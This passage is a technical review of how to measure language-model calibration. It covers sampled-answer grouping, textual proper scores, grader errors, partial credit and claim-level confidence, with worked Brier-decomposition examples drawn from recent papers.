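The evasive model has higher discrimination and a better Brier score because "Unknown" is easy to recognise as a wrong answer. Reporting the share of non-answers next to DSC would make this effect visible.

### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

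Another way to get probabilities for several answers is to ask the model the same question many times. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question. For mathematics questions with short or worked answers, they extracted the final result with fixed rules. For factual questions, they used a second model to group answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The share of samples in each group is the probability of that meaning.

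This produces a set of outcomes and a probability for each, but the set is incomplete. An answer that the model gives with 1% probability is missing from 50 samples about 60% of the time, and its estimated probability is then zero. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* cites evidence that common estimates of semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings, are too low.

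The groups change from question to question, so there is still no fixed category to recalibrate. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore evaluate only the largest group. Its share is the confidence, and the outcome is 1 if its meaning matches the reference answer. Ordinary PAV can handle these pairs of confidence and outcome. When there are many groups, even estimating the calibration of the whole distribution would be intractable.

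They ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. *Base models*, which are trained only to predict the next token, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even if they had a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration had no visible relation to accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation resembles the definition of MCB. Suppose a base model is right only 60% of the time when 70% of its samples agree. It could reduce its training loss by making those answers slightly less likely whenever its agreement is 70%. Training should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove that a model has calibrated confidence in its largest group exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The claim that training finds these adjustments is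 partly conjecture, and it requires that the model can predict, before the first word, how its answers will be distributed over meanings.

Two common changes to a base model interfere with this:

- **Tuning for preferred answers:** Many models tuned to follow instructions were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, a version trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated. A version further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did not. Only the first kind of training uses a proper score.
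- **Step-by-step reasoning:** On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. On school arithmetic, the most common answer was almost always right, but well under 100% of the samples agreed on it. A model usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

To test the explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of each model's own answers from the question alone. Across 15 combinations of Qwen2.5 model and answer style, those with more predictable answers were also better calibrated. They measured calibration with SmoothECE, which doesn't show how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. Running the isotonic decomposition on the same pairs would show this.

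Commercial models, which have all had further tuning, do much worse. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers per question from five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The ECE of the models' agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.67 across three benchmarks. Agreement can exceed accuracy because a model can give the same wrong answer all 50 times. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, Claude's agreement averaged 0.835, but its accuracy was 0.482. That gap alone implies an MCB of at least 0.125, half of UNC.

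Sampling also adds a small error. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one gets an average share of 0.62 in ten samples and 0.56 in 50, although its true probability is 0.50. This happens because the evaluator uses the same samples to pick the more common answer and to measure its share. Wang and colleagues instead choose the answer from half of the samples and measure its share in the other half. This lowered ECE in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but only by 0.006 to 0.020, so most of the measured miscalibration is real.

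### How the choice of groups changes the result

Suppose we ask a model where a summit will take place, and the right answer is Zurich. In ten samples, it answers "Zurich" four times, "Geneva" three times, "Geneva, Switzerland" twice and "Vienna" once.

| Grouped by | Largest group | Confidence | Outcome | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Zurich | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| City | Geneva | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
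| Country | Switzerland | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |

Every row uses the same samples, but the answer, the confidence and the outcome all depend on the grouping. The question's wording may settle whether an answer must name a city or only a country, but often it doesn't. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, notes that several valid groupings can exist at different levels of abstraction. For example, two doctors might recommend different drugs from the same class.

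A model can also be calibrated under one grouping of its answers but not under another, as Nakkiran and colleagues point out. Suppose that, on many such questions, a model gives 0.5 to one city, 0.3 to another in the same country and 0.2 to a city in a different country. These answers are right 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. When answers are grouped by city, the top answer has a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, so MCB is 0. When they are grouped by country, the top answer has a confidence of 0.8 but is right only 60% of the time, so MCB is 0.04.

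Even when everyone agrees on the level of detail, the tool that compares answers can misjudge whether two of them mean the same thing. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common tools on pairs of answers. Models that check whether one sentence implies another gave pairs of correct answers with very different lengths an average similarity of only 0.29. General-purpose text encoders made the opposite mistake, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. A language model looks less confident than it is when the tool splits equivalent answers, and more confident when it merges contradictory ones.

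Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to compare answers in the context of the question. Their best method separated right from wrong answers with a mean area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. A better way of comparing answers can therefore raise measured discrimination without any change to the model being evaluated.

The order in which answers are compared can also change the groups. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a procedure that compares each new answer only with the most probable member of each existing group, which saves many comparisons but assumes that matching is transitive. "Geneva" and "Zurich" may both join a group that starts with "Switzerland", but if "Geneva" comes first, "Zurich" starts a new group. As a check, the paper counts how often one group contains both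 an answer that matches the reference and one that doesn't. An evaluator could report this rate next to MCB and DSC, and recompute those two scores under a second reasonable grouping.

### Proper scores for a whole text

A forecast or assessment may also be a paragraph with several claims. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) introduced a way to build proper scores for such texts by turning them into reports about separate facts. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to students' reviews of each other's homework, with the instructor's reviews as the truth.

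A language model first summarises the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. For each point, it then determines whether a student's review agrees with it, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. Agreement counts as a probability of 1, disagreement as 0, and no mention as the point's base rate among the submissions for that assignment. A proper score compares these probabilities with the instructor's verdicts.

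The result is still proper if the language model misreads a student's view less than half the time. A student who knows nothing can't expect to gain by inventing comments. Lu and colleagues also choose the score for each point so that the total comes close to the instructor's grade for the review. On reviews from two algorithms courses, the correlation between the totals and the instructor's grades was 0.72, compared with 0.29 for the better of two earlier versions without this step.

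These scores come closer to meeting the requirements of the isotonic decomposition than a free-text answer does. Each point is a yes/no event with a base rate, and the three possible reports have an order. Suppose a point is true of 60 out of 100 submissions:

| Student's review | Submissions | Point is true | Probability as scored | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 40 | 36 | 1 | 0.90 |
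| Is silent | 40 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Disagrees | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |

The Brier score is 0.184, with an MCB of 0.016, a DSC of 0.072 and a UNC of 0.240. The reviews are useful but too categorical.

But that miscalibration may come from the method rather than the students. A student who writes that the base case is "likely correct" might mean 70%, but the method has only three values and may record it as 1. Lu and colleagues chose these values because the reviews in their data rarely expressed anything in between. Hedges like this carry much of the information in a forecast, so the language model would have to extract a finer probability.

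The choice of proper score also affects MCB. One score in this framework depends only on whether a report is above, below or equal to the base rate, so 0.90 and 1 are equivalent and overconfident agreement doesn't count as miscalibration. Lu and colleagues' scores define values only for the three reports. An evaluator would first have to extend them to probabilities such as 0.90, and MCB can depend on the extension chosen.

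The base rates are the hardest part to carry over to forecasting. An assignment has six to eight submissions, and the same point can be true of one and false of another. That is already a small sample for estimating a base rate, but a forecast may have only one case, since Ukraine's parliament confirms a particular prime minister only once. If the evaluator extracts the points from a news report after the event, every point is true, so the base rate is 1 and UNC is 0. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to write the statements before the event, including some that may turn out false. Each statement would then be an ordinary yes/no question.

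## How do grading errors and partial credit change the components?

When a model answers in free text, a grader decides which answers count as correct. The grader can be a string-matching rule, a person or another language model, and all three make mistakes. A grading error changes the miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty components even though the model's answers and confidence stay the same.

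### Errors unrelated to confidence

Suppose a grader rejects correct answers at rate $b$ and accepts wrong ones at rate $a$, whatever confidence the model stated. If a share $f$ of the answers at some confidence level are correct, the share marked correct is

$$(1-b)f+a(1-f)=a+(1-a-b)f .$$

The gap in measured accuracy between any two confidence levels is therefore multiplied by $1-a-b$. Resolution averages squared gaps, so it is multiplied by $(1-a-b)^2$. As long as $a+b$ is below 1, the levels keep their order, so DSC is also multiplied by $(1-a-b)^2$.

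For example, a calibrated model might give half its answers a 0.90 probability of being correct and the other half 0.30. A strict grader marks 42% of the correct answers wrong, and a lenient one marks 42% of the wrong answers correct.

| Grader | Marked correct at 0.90 | Marked correct at 0.30 | MCB | DSC | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.150 |
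| Strict ($a=0$, $b=0.42$) | 0.522 | 0.174 | 0.079 | 0.030 | 0.227 | 0.276 |
| Lenient ($a=0.42$, $b=0$) | 0.942 | 0.594 | 0.044 | 0.030 | 0.178 | 0.192 |

The model looks overconfident under the strict grader and underconfident under the lenient one. With either grader, it seems to have lost two thirds of its discrimination.

The damage gets worse if a developer uses the strict grader's marks to recalibrate the model. Recalibration replaces forecasts of 0.90 with 0.522 and forecasts of 0.30 with 0.174. This improves the Brier score by 0.079 when the forecasts are scored with the same marks, from 0.276 to 0.197, but worsens it by the same amount when they are scored against the truth, from 0.150 to 0.229.

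Random grading errors affect AUC less than DSC. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) show that when half the answers are correct, random errors move AUC towards 0.5 by about the share of wrong marks times $|2\,\text{AUC}-1|$. If a grader gets 10% of the marks wrong, an AUC of 0.90 falls to 0.82. Its distance from 0.5 shrinks by 20%, while DSC shrinks by 36%.

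### When exact match picks the wrong confidence rule

Real grading errors are rarely random. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied what happens when developers choose among ways of computing confidence using exact match, which accepts an answer only if its wording matches a reference answer. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B, answered 300 questions from three factual benchmarks and stated how likely each answer was to be right. Feng and colleagues used exact-match marks to fit logistic and isotonic recalibration maps on 107 questions. On another 48, they compared candidates that included the raw stated confidence, the recalibrated versions and a constant, and chose the one with the best Brier score for each combination of model and benchmark.

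Annotators then marked the answers to 90 held-out questions, after every prediction and choice had been fixed. They judged 115 answers correct and 26 incorrect, and most of the rest were refusals to answer. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 incorrect ones. The chosen rules scored 0.239 better than raw confidence under exact match, but 0.103 worse under the human marks (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166).

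Under the human marks, accuracy is 0.816 and UNC is 0.150. Raw confidence scored 0.117, which is better than the 0.150 from always forecasting the base rate, but the chosen rules scored 0.220. Attaching the model's true accuracy to every answer would have worked better than using those rules. A user who accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.80 would accept 57 fewer correct answers per 100 with the chosen rules and avoid only 8 more wrong ones.

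An algebraic identity explains the reversal. Let $p_i$ and $r_i$ be the confidence that two rules give to answer $i$, $y_i$ the true outcome and $s_i$ the grader's mark. Write $\Delta$ for the first rule's Brier score minus the second's. Expanding the squares gives

$$\Delta_{\text{grader}}-\Delta_{\text{truth}}=-\frac2n\sum_i(p_i-r_i)(s_i-y_i).$$

A wrong mark affects the comparison between the two rules only if they gave that answer different confidences. For one correct answer in the study, the isotonic map gave 0.72 and raw confidence gave 1.00. The true penalties are 0.078 and 0, so raw confidence is better by 0.078. Exact match marked the answer wrong, which changes the penalties to 0.518 and 1 and makes the isotonic map better by 0.482. The difference between the penalties therefore shifts by 0.56, twice the 0.28 gap between the two confidences. Every error exact match made was a correct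 answer marked wrong, so the errors added up in favour of whichever rule had less confidence in those answers.

The effect was much weaker when Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure with 255 new questions and chose one rule for all combinations. The isotonic map again did better under exact match, by 0.121. Raw confidence did better under the human marks, but only by 0.017, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.060. If refusals count as wrong answers, this difference rises to 0.051 and its interval excludes zero. The first study therefore shows that a reversal can happen, but the size it found may not be typical.

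Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found smaller grading errors on 100 questions from TriviaQA. Correcting the exact-match marks and dropping one disputed question raised measured accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909 for one model and from 0.88 to 0.919 for another. Measured calibration also improved, because a confident correct answer counts as overconfidence when the grader marks it wrong. But they checked only the answers that exact match had rejected. Such an audit misses wrong answers marked correct, so it can only raise measured accuracy.

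Grading errors can also create discrimination where there is none. Suppose a model states 0.70 for short answers and 0.50 for an equal number of long ones, but both kinds are right 60% of the time. If the grader rejects half of the correct long answers, the fractions marked correct are 0.60 for short answers and 0.30 for long ones, and DSC rises from 0 to 0.0225. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that response length distorts existing benchmarks in this way, because it influences both the grader's errors and some confidence methods. Language-model graders were less affected than traditional matching rules.

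### Better graders and corrected marks

Feng and colleagues built a grader, FactForm, to avoid one-sided errors. It accepts an answer that matches a reference. Otherwise it checks the answer against a short note of facts from Wikipedia, which another call to the model prepares without being given the answer. The grading model fills in a fixed form, and a program turns the form into a score between 0 and 1.

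FactForm was tested on 998 new answers, of which annotators labelled 400. The average of its errors on correct and on incorrect answers was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders. Its advantage came from answers that the benchmark marked wrong, about 30% of which were factually correct. On answers that the benchmark marked correct, a simple language-model judge given only the references had a lower error (0.192 against 0.244). FactForm no longer had the lowest average error when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek as the grading model.

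Better marks did not clearly lead to a better choice of confidence rule. On the earlier questions, FactForm's marks led to the same choice as human marks, but Feng and colleagues had used those questions to develop FactForm. On the new answers, its marks led to the isotonic map, as did those of most other graders, and that map was a negligible 0.002 worse than the best rule.

An evaluator can instead keep an imperfect grader and correct for its error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this for accuracy with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If the grader marks a share $m$ of the answers correct, the estimated accuracy is

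$$\hat f=\frac{m-a}{1-a-b}.$$

The same formula would recover the true frequencies if the evaluator applied it separately at each confidence level. In the example with the strict grader, it gives $0.522/0.58=0.90$ and $0.174/0.58=0.30$. The division also magnifies sampling error, here by a factor of 1.7. The evaluator also has to estimate $a$ and $b$ from answers that people have marked as well as the model. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$, an interval for accuracy narrower than 0.1 can require about 200 such answers, even if the model marks an unlimited number. If the error rates differ between confidence levels, the evaluator needs separate estimates for each level and therefore many more human marks.

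Human annotators also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a grader's error rates, when estimated from human marks, measure agreement with the annotator and not with the truth. The estimates can be corrected if the annotators' own error rates are known and their errors are independent of the grader's, given whether the answer is right. A misleading answer that fools both the annotator and the grader would violate that independence.

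Several groups use isotonic regression to convert a judge model's scores into expected human scores. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) does this for the completeness and groundedness of generated text. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that PAV preserves the average human score exactly on the data used to fit it. The paper also adds response length to the regression, because judges often favour longer responses regardless of quality.

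A conversion that gets the average right can still get the components wrong. In the example with the strict grader, an accepted answer is always correct, and a rejected one is correct 39% of the time. Converting the marks to 1 and 0.39 restores the true accuracy of 0.60. But the average converted mark is 0.71 for answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 and 0.49 for those with 0.30. DSC is then 0.011, compared with 0.030 from the unconverted marks and a true value of 0.090. It is too low because the conversion gives every rejected answer the same value, although a rejected answer with 0.90 confidence is much more likely to be correct than one with 0.30. Including the stated confidence in the conversion, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* includes length, should avoid this.

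Conversion also narrows the range of scores. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), isotonic regression raised the scores of three judge models to match those of expert panels. Since the highest possible score was still 5, the differences between the diagnosing models shrank. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) preserves the spread by matching the quantiles of judge scores to those of human scores. But a matched score is not the average human score for that judge score, so it cannot simply replace the outcome when calculating MCB.

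### Partial credit

A grader can also give credit between 0 and 1, such as the share of tests that a program passes. PAV then estimates the mean credit for answers with similar confidence. Under squared error, UNC is the variance of the credit, which follows from the general formulas in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026).

With partial credit, the average no longer determines UNC. Suppose a model's programs pass half of their tests on average. UNC is 0 if every program passes exactly half, but 0.25 if half the programs pass every test and the rest pass none. For a mean credit of $\bar y$, the pass/fail formula $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ gives only the maximum UNC, so an evaluator should report the variance as well as the mean.

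The logarithmic score is less suitable for partial credit. MCB and DSC still work, but a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.693 whether half the programs pass every test and the rest pass none, or every program passes exactly half its tests. UNC is therefore 0.693 even in the second case, where the outcome is certain.

Partial credit also means that "90% confident" has to be redefined. It could mean an expected credit of 0.90, a 90% chance of full credit, or a 90% chance of reaching some pass mark. For example, a program that is certain to pass exactly nine of ten equally weighted tests has an expected credit of 0.90 but no chance of full credit.

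Suppose a model states 0.80 for half its answers, which all get a credit of 0.80, and 0.40 for the other half, which all get 0.40. The components depend on what the evaluator takes the outcome to be:

| Outcome | MCB | DSC | UNC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 if credit is at least 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 if credit is full | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

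The same numbers are perfect forecasts of credit but terrible forecasts of full credit, so the prompt has to tell the model whether to state the expected credit or the chance of full credit. Expected credit is a natural choice for a summary that is still useful with one point missing. The chance of full credit matters more for a program that has to pass every test.

*Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (2025) called for calibration measures for text with continuous quality scores. In *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*, Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026) define calibration in a way that fits reading a forecast as expected credit: summaries with a predicted score of $p$ should have an average graded score of $p$. They trained a simple model to predict six quality scores, including completeness and conciseness, and fitted isotonic regression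 separately within clusters of similar texts. On separate test summaries, this method had the best or joint best ECE for all six scores. But other models had produced the graded scores, so the predictions were calibrated to those graders and not necessarily to human judgement.

Liu and colleagues also tried human ratings of faithfulness as the outcome, with a language model's scores as the forecasts:

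| Recalibration | ECE | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | 0.052 |
| Binning within clusters | 0.010 | 0.047 |
| Isotonic regression within clusters | 0.007 | 0.060 |

Isotonic regression gave the lowest ECE but the highest squared error, although the paper's text describes an improvement on both. All three rows have the same UNC, so if miscalibration fell, as the ECE suggests, DSC must have fallen by more than 0.008. A single isotonic map could not have reversed the order of any two summaries, but separate maps for each cluster can.

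### Long answers made of many claims

A biography can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. Evaluators can split it into single claims, get a confidence for each and treat each as a yes/no event. PAV then works as usual, but grading becomes harder. Meyer and colleagues had a model write five claims about each of 20 people and asked another model to check them against Wikipedia. The checker marked 20 claims as contradicted, but manual inspection overturned 15 of those verdicts.

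Wikipedia supported 83 claims, contradicted 5, and did not settle the other 12. Dropping those 12 gives an accuracy of 0.94 and a UNC of 0.054, while counting them as wrong gives 0.83 and 0.141. This choice can therefore change UNC by more than MCB or DSC would usually differ between models.

Estimating the model's confidence in each claim is also difficult. One approach samples several answers and counts how many contain the claim. *DECK* (2026) lists two open problems with estimating confidence for claims instead of whole answers: matching claims across samples that paraphrase or reorder them, and assigning token-based confidence to a claim that can be worded in different ways.

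When a model chooses which claims to make, adding easy ones can improve its score. Suppose it makes ten hard claims with a confidence of 0.60 and six are right. MCB and DSC are zero and the Brier score is 0.24. If it adds ten trivial claims, such as that a scientist was a person, with a confidence of 1.00 and all are correct, the Brier score halves to 0.12 and DSC rises to 0.04, even though its forecasts for the hard claims are no better.

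Training can encourage such padding. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) reward a model for each correct claim but subtract 0.6 for every claim, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. When they added a Brier term to this reward, about 95% of stated confidences ended up above 0.9. Sampled answers contain different claims, and the differences in correctness far outweighed the reward for well-chosen confidence. They therefore trained confidence separately, on pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidence.

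The results for Llama-3.1-8B on the FactBench benchmark show why accuracy has to accompany these scores. UNC and DSC − MCB follow from the published accuracy and Brier score:

| Training stage | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | UNC | DSC − MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before confidence training | 0.781 | 0.605 | 0.200 | 0.171 | −0.029 |
| After confidence training | 0.825 | 0.648 | 0.214 | 0.144 | −0.070 |
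| After further accuracy training | 0.844 | 0.667 | 0.195 | 0.132 | −0.063 |

Confidence training helped the model rank its claims, but its stated confidences did even worse than before against a constant forecast equal to its accuracy. In the last row, MCB must be at least 0.063. Liu and Wang emphasise AUC, which makes sense for filtering out doubtful claims, because filtering requires only a ranking. But their system also prints the confidence next to each remaining claim, and readers will take it at face value.

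**The number of claims varies between answers.** Suppose nine answers have five claims each and 90% of those claims are right, while a tenth answer has 55 claims and 40% are right. Pooling all the claims gives an accuracy of 62.5%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen claim is right. Averaging over answers gives 85%, which is the accuracy of the average answer. PAV works with either approach, since an evaluator can count answers equally by weighting each claim by one divided by the number of claims in its answer.

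**Claims depend on each other.** Amit and colleagues studied this with tasks whose long outputs have a single correct solution, such as multiplying matrices or translating DNA sequences letter by letter, so a program can mark each part without a human or model judge. Across more than 50 models, when 15% of the earlier parts were wrong, later parts were right only about half the time.

Some of that pattern may come from the grading. The program compares parts by position, so a single omission can make everything after it count as wrong. Aligning the outputs before comparing them raised measured accuracy, especially on the logic task. Amit and colleagues also edited the earlier parts of DNA translations and had the models generate the next part again. Adding errors lowered that part's accuracy, and correcting errors raised it by less, so earlier mistakes also seem to cause later ones.

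Claims in the same answer can be right or wrong together, so evaluators should resample whole answers when estimating sampling error. Calibration on individual claims also doesn't determine how reliable the whole answer is. If ten claims each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 35% if they are independent and 90% if they are always either all correct or all wrong. Claim-level miscalibration (MCB) is zero in both cases. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) leaves confidence for interdependent claims as an open problem.

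As with questions of mixed difficulty, a model can get a high DSC across all claims by telling easy topics from hard ones, even if it can't find the errors within an answer. Amit and colleagues therefore also computed AUC within single outputs, and for many models it was only between 0.45 and 0.70. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy and lowered ECE but made the ranking worse. In a statistical analysis, the higher accuracy accounted for the better ECE.

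Abbasli and colleagues compared claim-level confidence with other methods on six models. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, claim-level confidence had an ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling of whole-answer probabilities, but its AUC was much lower, at 0.623 against 0.765. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, its ECE was 0.412 against 0.118, which they attribute to the model confidently repeating the misconceptions.

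The TruthfulQA labels look doubtful, though. Another method in the comparison had an ECE and a Brier score of 0.997 each for GPT-4o, with an AUC of 0.500. These scores are possible only if nearly all the outcomes are the same. GPT-4o is unlikely to be right, or wrong, on more than 99% of these questions, so the poor result for claim-level confidence may come from the grading rather than the model.
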